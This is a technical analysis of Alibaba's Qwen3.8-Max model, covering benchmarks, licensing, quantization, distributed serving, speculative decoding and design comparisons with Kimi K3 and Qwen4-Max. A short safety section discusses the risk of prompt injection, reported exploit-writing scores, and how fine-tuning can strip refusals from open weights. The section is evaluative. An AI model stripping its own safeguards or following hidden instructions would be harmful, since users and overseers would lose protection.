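### Human votes and the September snapshot

On Arena, people enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena uses these votes to calculate Elo ratings. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Other Chinese AI Models Shine in Arena Rankings* (2026) gives the rankings on 10 August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the vision result, and TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) gives the September result.

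| Leaderboard | Date in 2026 | Rank | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 10 August | 6th | 1,497 |
| Code | 10 August | 8th | – |
| Front-end web development | 10 August | 4th | 1,667 |
| Vision | August, on debut | 2nd | 1,301 |
| Front-end web development, 0902 snapshot | 2 September | 1st | 1,691 |

Ranks make the differences between the top models look larger than they are. In August, Opus 5 had 1,686 points in web development, 19 more than Qwen3.8-Max. Under the Elo formula, that gap means people would prefer Opus 5's work to Qwen3.8-Max's 53% of the time.

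TechNode mentions only further post-training for the September snapshot, so the architecture is presumably unchanged. Alibaba says the snapshot raised the web development rating from 1,669 to 1,691. That was enough for first place, but a 22-point gain means people would choose the new version over the old one in only about 53 of 100 comparisons.

Arena is useful because Alibaba doesn't choose the prompts or the judges. But voters see each page briefly and may not test everything on it. In the 雷峰网 trial, Qwen3.8-Max put a lot of work into lighting and surfaces, but clicking on the main spheres in its first version did nothing. A model that works this way could do better in a vote than in a test that checks every button.

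### Where it stood by December

On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gave the September snapshot an index score of 34, ten points below the median for models at similar prices. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 58, because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index with different tests.

In August, the model was close to the top. It has since dropped partly because newer models have come out, and the new tests may also suit it less well. They include Terminal-Bench 4.1, whereas Alibaba reported results on version 2.1, where most leading models scored between 84 and 89. A high score on an old version is a poor predictor of the score on the next one. *GLM-5.3* reports 88.2 for Z.ai's own model on version 2.1 but 28.3 on version 3.0.

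Artificial Analysis also measured how much work the snapshot needed to get its score:

| 1 December 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | Median of comparable models |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (version 5.0.2) | 34 | 44 |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 151 million | 65.8 million |
| Time per task | 43.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes |

The average task cost $10.03, and most of that went on input rather than the model's long reasoning. The whole index took 14.6 billion input tokens, about 97 for every token the model wrote. Even if Alibaba had billed all of them at the stored-text rate of $0.25 per million, they would have cost about $3,650. The output, at $6 per million, cost about $900.

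The long output does matter for the time per task, which Artificial Analysis calculates by dividing the number of output tokens by the speed of the service. The service ran at 66 tokens per second, so 43.3 minutes corresponds to about 170,000 tokens.

Artificial Analysis now lists the snapshot as deprecated and suggests Qwen4-Max instead. All these results are for the hosted model. The Artificial Analysis page for the open checkpoint, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, showed no index score in late November. The open weights may perform similarly on text, but nobody seems to have published an independent measurement that confirms this.

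Alibaba reported that its model was practically level with Opus 4.8 on the 600 public tasks of Automation-Bench and about 2 points behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai's card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores on a newer version of the test, 1.0.6, with Qwen3.8-Max at 39.8, Opus 4.8 at 41.0, GPT-5.6 Sol at 45.8 and Kimi K3 at 46.7. Z.ai competes with Alibaba, so it isn't a neutral source, but the order is similar to that in the August index, where Kimi K3 was also ahead.

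### Safety and cyber tests

Qwen's model card contains no safety results, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, how easily users can get around those refusals, or whether instructions hidden in a web page or file can take control of the model. Hidden instructions are a serious risk for a model that reads other people's files and runs commands for days.

Governments don't seem to have tested Qwen3.8-Max. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests some Chinese models. In early December, its news list included assessments of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but none of Qwen3.8-Max. A search for academic safety tests of the model also found none.

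Kimi K3 is the most comparable model that governments have tested. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found that it did better than GLM-5.2 on preliminary cyber tests and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits (working attacks on a software flaw). Qwen3.8-Max might behave better or worse, because it comes from a different company and safeguards depend much more on training than on size.

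Z.ai reports some figures for Qwen3.8-Max's cyber skills. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in real software. ExploitGym is harder and requires the model to produce working exploits. Z.ai ran the ExploitGym test itself, but its model card doesn't make clear who ran CyberGym.

| | CyberGym | ExploitGym, solved in 6 hours (of 869) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.5 | 26 (probably) |
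| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 293 |

Qwen3.8-Max matches Opus 4.8 at triggering flaws but appears to be far behind at turning them into attacks. Speed explains some of this gap. Z.ai adjusted the time limit to each model's usual output speed, which it put at 47 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-Max and 115 for GLM-5.3. Six hours therefore allowed at most about 1 million tokens for Qwen and 2.5 million for GLM. But Kimi K3 solved more than twice as many tasks as Qwen at only 40 tokens per second.

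GLM-5.3 is also the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If Z.ai's figures are right, Qwen3.8-Max trails them by more than that in writing exploits.

These tests measure what the model can do when asked for an attack, and a low score may partly reflect refusals. Refusals offer limited protection in the open checkpoint, because anyone with enough hardware can remove them by training the weights further.

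## What can be downloaded, and what does it take to run?

The files that Alibaba released on 12 August contain only the part of Qwen3.8-Max that reads and writes text. According to vLLM's Qwen guide, they include no vision parameters, so users can't turn on image input.

| | Open checkpoint | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text, images and video |
| Reasoning before the answer | Always | Optional |
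| Context window | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 | A million tokens by default |
| Tools | Whatever the user's harness supplies | The same, plus Alibaba's built-in tools |

The compulsory reasoning matters most for simple jobs. For example, the hosted model can sort an email into one of five folders by answering with a single word, but the open checkpoint has to write some reasoning first, even at the lowest effort setting.

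Qwen's model card doesn't name the built-in tools. A Qwen researcher quoted in Willison's *64 posts tagged “qwen”* said the built-in tools for the hosted version of Qwen3.5 were search and a code interpreter. People who run the open checkpoint can connect similar tools through a harness.

At launch, the hosted model cost $2 per million input tokens, or $0.25 if the service had already stored the input, and $6 per million output tokens, according to Wallstreetcn's *性能与Anthropic Fable 5相当！阿里巴巴发布千问3.8-MAX，2.4万亿个参数，长程自动编程表现出色*. Customers in China paid about 15% less, at 12 yuan for input and 36 yuan for output, according to Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* puts Claude Fable 5's output price at $50, more than eight times Qwen3.8-Max's $6.

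### The licence

The open checkpoint has its own licence, the Qwen3.8-Max License. According to Wallstreetcn, it lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune, host and redistribute the model, and sell products derived from it. Large businesses have to meet two conditions:

- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the model's name.
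- A company that offers "model as a service" or an "AI work assistant" needs separate permission for commercial use once its group's revenue passes $50 million in any 12 consecutive months.

The first of those business types covers any service that gives third parties access to the model's output or to fine-tuning while the provider keeps control of the inputs or parameters, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026). eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) adds that companies don't need permission for internal use, and that some single-purpose and non-productivity tools are exempt.

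Suppose a travel site with 150 million monthly users adds a booking assistant built on the model. The site has to display the model's name, but it probably doesn't need permission, because the assistant has a single purpose. A cloud company with $60 million in annual revenue that rents out access to the model does need permission, even if only $100,000 of that revenue comes from the model.

Wallstreetcn and Forkast both describe the second condition as a limit on total revenue, and the very similar clause in Kimi K3's licence also limits total revenue. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* instead describes a limit on the revenue of services built on the model, which would be a much looser rule.

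Before the release, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of large commercial users' revenue. Accounts of the final licence mention no fixed share, though Alibaba could still ask for a share when a company requests permission.

The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has none of these conditions. Its licence, Apache 2.0, allows commercial use at any scale and mainly requires people who pass the model on to keep the licence text and notices. Many, but not all, earlier Qwen models also used Apache 2.0. An older Qwen licence, included in the ScanCode LicenseDB collection of licence texts, required companies to request permission if their product had more than 100 million monthly users.

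### Is it open source?

The release isn't open source by the definition of the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit whose criteria most developers use, though Zhang and Yicai Global both call it that. Under that definition, a licence can't discriminate against particular users or lines of business, as Qwen's does. Willison makes the same complaint about similar licences in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, though not about Qwen's specifically. He gives Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, credit for calling its model "open weight" instead. Qwen's model card uses the term "open release", not "open source".

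Forkast argues that the licence protects Alibaba's own cloud business from competitors that would sell the same model. The licence is stricter than DeepSeek's, which is royalty-free, and Meta's Llama licence, which allows free commercial use below 700 million monthly users (Forkast, *alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models*).

Researchers and small companies can do almost anything with the model, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* compares its terms to the permissive MIT licence. Vercel, which sells access to many models through one service, describes the terms as "not unrestricted". "Open weight" is a more accurate label than "open source", both because of the restrictions and because Alibaba hasn't released the training data. The permission rule may have a larger effect than its threshold of $50 million a year suggests, since many of the companies with enough hardware to host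 a model this size earn more than that.

### How much memory the weights take

At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 2.42 trillion parameters take 4.84 TB. Halving the number of bits halves the memory:

| Version | Calculated size | Size of the files | Nvidia B300 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 4.84 TB | 4.89 TB | 24 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 2.42 TB | 2.50 TB | 16 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1.21 TB | 1.45 TB | 8 |

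The file sizes and chip counts come from vLLM's guide. The files are larger than calculated because they include the multi-token prediction layer and because the compressed versions keep some parameters at higher precision.

A typical server has eight B300 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, or 2.30 TB in total. The 4-bit version fits on one server. The 8-bit version is slightly too large for one, according to SGLang's guide, and needs two.

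In its launch post, vLLM says that the model requires at least two B300 servers, or one at 4 bits. Wallstreetcn applies the two-server minimum to both the 8-bit and the 16-bit version, probably because the launch post mentions both and then gives a single minimum. But two servers have 4.61 TB of memory, less than the 16-bit weights alone, so the figure can be true only at 8 bits. vLLM's guide specifies 24 chips, or three servers, for the 16-bit version, and according to SGLang's guide, 16 chips aren't enough. Yet the default command in vLLM's guide puts the 16-bit files on two servers, where B300s would run out of memory.

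The chips must have room for more than the weights, because each conversation also takes up memory. In vLLM's test of the 4-bit version on eight chips, the remaining memory was enough for 25 conversations of 262,144 tokens or 506 of 9,240 tokens.

In short conversations, the Gated DeltaNet layers can take up more of this space than the KV cache. SGLang normally reserves five copies of these layers' memory per conversation so it can reuse text it has already processed. At 16 bits, the five copies take 1.4 GB, as much as the KV cache for about 15,000 tokens.

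### Rounding parameters to 4 bits

Quantization means rounding numbers so they can be stored with fewer bits. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each block of 16 parameters shares a scale, a number that multiplies all of them.

Suppose a block includes the parameters 0.12, −0.05, 0.31 and −0.60. Dividing them by a scale of 0.1 gives 1.2, −0.5, 3.1 and −6, which round to 1, −0.5, 3 and −6. The model then works with 0.10, −0.05, 0.30 and −0.60, all close to the originals. But if the same block also includes a 6, the scale has to rise to 1, and the four parameters become 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.5. Small blocks limit this loss of precision because one outlier can affect only 15 other parameters.

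The routed experts are stored at 4 bits per parameter, and an 8-bit scale for every 16 parameters adds half a bit to each, so they take 4.5 bits per parameter, or 1.33 TB. Everything else is kept at 16 bits and takes another 0.1 TB. Together, the two account for nearly all of the 1.45 TB file.

NVIDIA (2026) made its own 4-bit version and compared it with the original:

| Test | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
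| GPQA Diamond | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.4 | 40.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| AA-LCR (long texts) | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| IFBench | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 76.0 | 76.4 |

The 4-bit version scored the same or higher on five of the six tests. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model, so these differences are probably noise, and any real loss is too small for the tests to detect. vLLM compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions and also found higher scores at 4 bits. The largest gain, 4.4 points on the AIME 2025 maths problems, is four more correct answers in 90 attempts.

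Smaller models can lose more quality when quantized. Willison describes an experiment by Sam Rose in which reducing Qwen3.5-9B from 16 to 8 bits barely reduced its quality, but the 4-bit version kept only about 90% of the original quality. None of these tests covers work that lasts for days, where small errors have more time to add up.

NVIDIA's 16-bit results are also an independent test of the open checkpoint. They match Qwen's published result on GPQA Diamond, but are two to three points lower on Humanity's Last Exam and IFBench and almost 11 points lower on Terminal Bench. The harness may explain much of the Terminal Bench gap, since Qwen used Claude Code and NVIDIA doesn't name its harness.

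Going below 4 bits is riskier for agents. Willison reports that Dan Woods ran the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on a laptop by reading experts from its disk as needed. A 2-bit version broke tool calling, so Woods switched to 4 bits. In Qwen3.8-Max, each token uses ten routed experts in each layer, which total 26 GB at 4 bits. A disk that reads 7 GB per second would need 3.7 seconds for each token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than ten hours unless the computer kept the most-used experts in memory.

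### Splitting the model across chips

Even at 4 bits per weight, the model has to be split across several chips, and the chips have to exchange data however it is split.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. With eight chips, each one handles 8 of the 64 query heads in a gated attention layer and multiplies their outputs by its own part of the output matrix. Each chip produces a partial vector of 8,192 numbers, and the chips then add the eight vectors together entry by entry. The 64 heads have to divide evenly, so 8 or 16 chips will work but 12 won't. There are only four key-value heads, so eight chips have to store each head's keys and values twice, which doubles the total memory for the KV cache.

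If the expert layers use tensor parallelism too, the chips have to exchange and add up their partial results twice per layer, or 184 times per token. At 133 tokens per second, the speed vLLM measured on eight chips, that leaves 41 microseconds for each exchange and the calculations before it. SGLang's developers made the model 6–13% faster by merging these additions with neighbouring steps.

Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and places different experts on different chips. With 16 chips, each holds 32 of a layer's 512 routed experts, and a token's ten experts are spread over seven or eight chips on average. In each of the 92 layers, the chip handling the token sends the token's hidden vector to those chips, which run their experts and send back the results to be added up. Tensor parallelism would instead cut each expert into 16 strips only 128 numbers wide, which GPUs process inefficiently.

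Sending tokens between chips takes more time than it saves for a single user, but with many users, each expert gets enough tokens to keep its chip busy. In vLLM's tests, throughput reached 4,300 tokens per second per chip with expert parallelism and 2,170 with tensor parallelism, counting both input and output. The expert-parallel test also used faster communication software, which explains part of the gap, and twice as many chips.

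In such a set-up, each chip often keeps a full copy of the attention layers and handles its own conversations, which is called data parallelism. The chips then don't need to exchange data during attention, but they use more memory. Red Hat AI's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4-FP8* runs this way. It stores expert weights in 4 bits and attention weights in 8 bits, so the 40 billion attention parameters take up 40 GB on every chip.

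Chips can also work as a pipeline, each holding several consecutive layers and passing its results to the next. This suits long prompts, because the first chip can start on the second part of the prompt while the next chip processes the first part. On prompts of 8,192 tokens, LMSYS measured 8,363 tokens per second per chip with a pipeline and 5,151 with expert parallelism. A pipeline is less useful for generating the answer, since each new token has to pass through all the layers before the next token can start. LMSYS therefore used one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers, and moved the KV cache and DeltaNet memory from the first group to the second.

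### Drafting several tokens ahead

A model normally needs a full pass through all its layers for every token it generates, which LMSYS (2025) calls a "critical bottleneck". With few users, the chips spend much of each pass waiting for parameters from memory or results from other chips. Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity to check several tokens at once, and checking four takes little longer than computing one.

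The guesses come from the multi-token prediction component, a small add-on that predicts the next token from the main model's last hidden vector and the newest token. According to Qwen's model card, it was "trained with multiple steps", which probably means it learned to continue from its own guesses. If the component has the same structure as one of the main layers, each guess uses about 3 billion parameters, including the output matrix, compared with 95 billion for a full pass.

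One round works like this:

1. The multi-token prediction component drafts three tokens, one after another.
2. The full model processes the three drafts together in one pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. The serving program checks the drafts in order. At the first one it rejects, it draws a replacement and discards the rest.
4. If it accepts all three, the same pass also provides a fourth token.

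The check leaves each token as likely as it would be without drafting. If p is the full model's probability for the drafted token and q is the drafting component's, the program accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. In the earlier example, the full model gave "Paris" 70.5%, "the" 26% and "a" 3.5%. Suppose the drafting component gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The program always accepts a drafted "Paris", but accepts a drafted "the" 65% of the time and a drafted "a" 35% of the time. After a rejection, it draws only from tokens to which the full model gives a higher probability than the drafting component does, which here means "Paris". "The" therefore comes up 0.4 × 0.65 = 26% of the time, which matches the full model's probability.

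The program accepts 79.5% of drafts in this example. If each draft has an 80% chance of acceptance once those before it have passed, one round produces on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.95 tokens

About half of all rounds produce four tokens, and a fifth produce only one.

Rejected draft tokens are harder to undo in the Gated DeltaNet layers than in gated attention, where the program can delete them from the KV cache. A DeltaNet layer has already overwritten its memory, and saving a copy after every token would take about 0.6 GB per position, or 2.3 GB for a round of four. SGLang can instead save each token's key, value and two gate numbers (a and b in the update rule), which take only a few hundred bytes per head. Once it knows which draft tokens were accepted, it repeats their updates, starting from the last saved memory.

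### How fast it runs

These are the speeds for a single user, in output tokens per second:

| Tester | Set-up | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 8-bit, 16 chips | 130 | 307 |
| vLLM | 4-bit, 8 chips | 133 | 304 |
| LMSYS | 4-bit, 8 chips | – | 346 |
| LMSYS | 4-bit, 8 chips, separate draft model | – | 378 |

Drafting made the model about 2.3 times as fast in vLLM's tests. The speedup is smaller than the number of tokens per round because drafting takes time and processing four tokens can involve up to 40 routed experts per layer, instead of the ten used for one token.

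LMSYS got 3.3 tokens per round, which corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 87% with three drafts. The separate draft model, DSpark, raised the number of tokens per round to 4, but it takes up additional memory. SGLang's guide reduces the context window to 200,000 tokens on B300s to make room for it.

Drafting helps much less when the chips are already busy. With one draft per round, vLLM measured an acceptance rate of 64.8% and a gain of only 3.4% for a single user. With 256 requests at once, drafting made the model 23% slower. SGLang turns drafting off in its 8-bit set-up for maximum throughput. LMSYS found that drafting increased throughput by 10% under heavy load, but its tests fixed the output at 3.3 tokens per round instead of measuring how many drafts the model accepted.

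Operators also have to choose between serving one user quickly and serving many users cheaply. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024, LMSYS reached these two extremes with the 4-bit version:

| | Speed for each user | Total tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest response | 334 | 108 |
| Highest throughput | 36 | 5,126 |

At Alibaba's launch prices, one such request costs 2.25 cents if none of the input is already stored. At the highest throughput, a chip completes about 2,000 of these requests an hour, which would cost $45 through the hosted service. At the setting that returns each answer fastest, it completes 42 an hour, which would cost 95 cents. A company that keeps its chips busy all day can therefore save money by running the open checkpoint, but a small team that wants fast answers would almost certainly pay less by using Alibaba's service.

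## How does the design compare with Kimi K3 and with Alibaba's later models?

Kimi K3 is the most similar model to Qwen3.8-Max outside Alibaba. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, about two weeks before Alibaba released the open Qwen3.8-Max checkpoint. The K3 figures in this table come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, which goes through the configuration file.

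| | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.4 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 95 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 92 | 93 |
| Fixed-memory attention layers | 69 (Gated DeltaNet) | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) |
| Layers that attend to all earlier tokens | 23 | 24 |
| Hidden vector | 8,192 numbers | 7,168 numbers |
| Routed experts per layer | 512, of which 10 run | 896, of which 16 run |
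| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 2 |
| Native context window | 262,144 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Multi-token prediction | Yes | No |

Press accounts of K3 are less consistent. Wallstreetcn reports 96 layers in one paragraph and 93 in another. It puts the number of active parameters at 103 billion.

### Finer forgetting

A Gated DeltaNet head multiplies its whole memory by a single number, a, at each token. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Zhang and colleagues developed for Kimi Linear, uses a separate number for each of the 128 entries of the key:

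Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(aₜ)(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ) + bₜvₜkₜᵀ

Diag(aₜ) is a matrix with those 128 numbers on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If the memory holds (3, 7), Gated DeltaNet with a = 0.5 shrinks it to (1.5, 3.5). KDA could use 1 for the first entry and 0.1 for the second, which gives (3, 0.7). A head can therefore keep one detail while clearing another.

K3 also limits how much a head can forget in one step. The configuration file sets a lower bound of −5, so an entry probably keeps at least e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of its value. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), this limit keeps the chunk-by-chunk calculation stable.

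Moonshot says KDA makes K3 generate text up to 6.3 times as fast at a million tokens. The comparison is presumably with standard attention in every layer, so it measures the benefit of a hybrid design, which Qwen3.8-Max also uses. It doesn't show that KDA is better than Gated DeltaNet.

The other 24 layers differ more from Qwen's. They compress each token's keys and values into one short vector, from which all 96 heads reconstruct their own keys and values. Based on the configuration file, each layer stores 576 numbers per token, compared with 2,048 in Qwen3.8-Max. For 1,010,000 tokens, K3's cache would take about 28 GB at 16 bits, while Qwen's takes 95 GB.

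Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 has no rotary position encoding either. It presumably gets the order of the tokens from the KDA layers, which process them in sequence. Moonshot therefore had no rotation speeds to adjust when it extended the model's context to a million tokens.

### Attention residuals

In Qwen3.8-Max, all 184 corrections to the hidden vector have equal weight, so each makes up only a small share of the vector by the last layer, an effect Moonshot calls dilution.

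K3 lets each layer choose how much to take from the earlier ones. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

xₗ = Σᵢ wₗᵢvᵢ

wₗᵢ = exp(qₗ · Norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(qₗ · Norm(vⱼ))

The input to layer l is xₗ. The token's embedding is v₀, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the outputs of earlier layers. The query qₗ is a learned vector that is the same for all tokens, but the weights vary by token because the outputs do. If the embedding and two earlier layers score 0, 0 and 2, they get weights of about 11%, 11% and 79%. The weights come from the same softmax that standard attention uses, applied across layers instead of across the text.

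Keeping every earlier output takes memory, so K3 adds up the outputs in blocks of 12, and its layers select from the block totals. Even the last layers have fewer than 20 options.

Moonshot claims that attention residuals raise training efficiency by about 25% with less than 2% overhead. Raschka, citing the technical report, puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use, and describes the improvement as small but consistent. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports an outside test that supports this, in which developers added attention residuals to models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. The prediction error fell by about 0.017, which is 1.7% in perplexity, and the GSM8K score rose by 4.9 points. Of K3's three main changes, attention residuals have the best independent support, though the test models were hundreds of times smaller than K3.

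### Experts that work on a shorter vector

K3's expert layers first compress the hidden vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. The routed experts process the short version, and a final matrix expands their combined output again:

y = U · Norm(Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(Dx)) + shared experts

D and U are the compressing and expanding matrices. The shared experts still work on the full vector.

Halving the vector halves each routed expert, from 66 million parameters to 33 million. K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers, so they take 2.7 trillion parameters instead of 5.4 trillion. For each token, K3 uses 16 experts per layer, with 48.6 billion parameters in total, only slightly more than the 46.3 billion in the ten per layer that Qwen3.8-Max uses. The two extra matrices add about 4.7 billion. Halving the vector also halves the data that chips send each other when the experts are on different chips.

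The benefit may depend on how sparse the model is. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) tested the idea in a model with 8 billion parameters, replacing 128 experts with 256 half-width ones. Scores rose by only 0.21 points on text and 0.37 on images. The final Youtu model doesn't use the change, partly because it is only moderately sparse. K3 runs 1.8% of its routed experts for each token, compared with 6.3% for the Youtu model.

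Moonshot AI also had to keep all 896 experts in use. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a method called Quantile Balancing, which allocates tokens based on the distribution of the router's scores. Unlike the load-balancing loss, it has no weight to tune.

Moonshot says the changes in Kimi K3 together give it about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2, the previous generation. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains this as how much the model improves for a given amount of training compute. The figure includes gains from better data and training methods, and Moonshot's launch post doesn't break it down. If attention residuals contributed a factor of 1.25, everything else together contributed a factor of 2.

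### Are the large Chinese models converging?

Tencent Tech argues in the Wallstreetcn article that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have similar designs. Both have 2 to 3 trillion parameters, of which they use about 100 billion per token. They use full attention in roughly a quarter of their layers and are designed for a million tokens of context. Both also keep earlier reasoning in the context during long tasks, and both have custom licences. Tencent Tech considers the remaining differences in architecture to be minor optimisations.

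Later releases strengthen part of this argument. On 4 November, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, in which the 24 full-attention layers use an indexer, a small learned component, to select at most 2,048 earlier tokens. Twelve days later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with a very similar change. Raschka also lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash as having KDA, sparse attention and a residual path with four streams.

The models' sizes have not converged, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, less than half as many as K3, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion per token. MiniMax's M2 models don't use the hybrid.

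The designs look alike partly because the labs build on each other's papers. KDA extends Gated DeltaNet, and Alibaba's sparse attention takes its main idea from DeepSeek. Labs that work this way will produce similar models even if a better design exists, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the shared design is the best one than independent discoveries would be. The labs also run their own tests, as Moonshot did when it compared attention ratios for Kimi Linear, but those tests mostly cover variations on designs that other labs have already published.

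Labs that use hybrids seem to have largely settled on three fixed-memory layers for each precise layer. At least some of the other parts are more than minor optimisations, since Alibaba soon replaced several of them.

### Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the first model with the new parts, on 26 August, two weeks after the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. LMSYS calls it an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. The model has 125 billion parameters in its main network and 51 billion more in a lookup table, and it uses 6 billion per token. Gated DeltaNet appears in 36 of its 48 layers.

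The other 12 use Qwen Sparse Attention, which searches the text coarsely before it attends to anything precisely:

1. The layer computes a small index key of 128 numbers for each token and averages every four neighbouring keys into one, so each block of four tokens has a single key.
2. Four small queries from the current token score every block.
3. The layer keeps the 512 best blocks, which contain 2,048 tokens, plus up to three recent tokens that don't yet fill a block.
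4. Standard attention runs on the original keys and values of those tokens only.

The score of block b is

s = (1/√128) Σₕ max(0, qₕ · k_b)

where the sum runs over the four queries. If they match the block's key with 40, −10, 8 and 0, the negative match counts as zero and the score is 48/11.3, or 4.2.

This saves a great deal of computation on long texts. In Qwen3.8-Max, comparing a new token with a million earlier ones takes about eight times as much computation as applying all the active parameters. If its 23 gated attention layers used this indexer, the comparisons would take about 5% as much computation as applying the active parameters. Most of that would be the indexer's search through 250,000 blocks.

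It saves no memory, because any token might be needed later, so the layer has to keep all the original keys and values. The index keys add about 3% to the cache.

The indexer can also hurt retrieval, because attention can't find a detail if the indexer skips its block, and averaging may hide one relevant token among three irrelevant ones. Raschka explains in *Qwen Sparse Attention* that DeepSeek's version ranks individual tokens instead. That avoids the averaging but gives the indexer four times as many keys to search.

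### Four residual branches

Flash-Next also replaces the single hidden vector that runs through the layers with four parallel ones. In simplified form, a layer reads from them and writes back like this:

h = Σⱼ gⱼ ⊙ rⱼ

rⱼ ← rⱼ + cⱼF(h)

The four branches are r₁ to r₄, F is the attention or expert step, and the gates gⱼ and write strengths cⱼ depend on the current token. Suppose one entry is 4, 1, 0 and −2 in the four branches, and the gates are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The layer reads the weighted sum, 4.1. If it outputs 2 and the write strengths are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the branches become 6, 2, 0 and −2. A later layer can still read the −2, whereas a single vector would have mixed it with everything else.

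Attention and the experts still process one vector, so the extra computation is small. Qwen's branches serve a similar purpose to K3's attention residuals, but K3 reads from a growing list of earlier blocks, while Qwen has a fixed number of branches that every layer can update.

### N-gram embeddings

An n-gram is a short run of consecutive tokens. Normally the model looks up each token by itself, so "York" gets the same first vector in "New York" as in "Duke of York", and attention has to add the context. Flash-Next adds a second lookup in its second layer, based on the current token and the one or two before it.

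A vocabulary of 250,000 tokens allows more than 60 billion pairs, far too many for each to have its own row. The model therefore uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns each pair into a row number between 1 and 20 million. Different pairs sometimes get the same row, so the model has eight tables for pairs, each with its own calculation, and two pairs will almost never share a row in all eight. It has another eight tables for triples, also with their own calculations.

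Each lookup returns 160 numbers, and the 16 results together form a vector of 2,560, the same length as Flash-Next's hidden vector. A gate controls how much of it is added to each branch. The tables hold 51.2 billion parameters, but a token uses only 2,560 of them.

In *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, Deutscher (2026) compares the n-gram parameters to a cache of often-repeated calculations. The comparison is helpful, but training sets the values in the n-gram tables, as with any other parameter, and the model doesn't add to them while it runs.

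The row numbers depend only on the text, so the serving program can work them out early and keep the tables in ordinary computer memory. On four H200 chips, LMSYS found that moving the tables there cut the weights on each chip from 84 to 60 GiB and left room for 79% more tokens of context, with practically no loss of speed. Routed experts are much harder to move off the chips, because the program can't work out in advance which ones a token will use.

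### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba brought all three changes to its largest model on 16 November. Qwen4-Max has a main network of 2.4 trillion parameters, like Qwen3.8-Max, but uses 71 billion per token instead of 95 billion. Its n-gram tables hold another 328 billion, for a total of about 2.7 trillion.

Alibaba doesn't seem to have explained how it removed the 24 billion active parameters. Running five routed experts per layer instead of ten would have cut Qwen3.8-Max to about 72 billion active parameters, so fewer or smaller experts could account for the whole reduction. Smaller attention layers could also have contributed.

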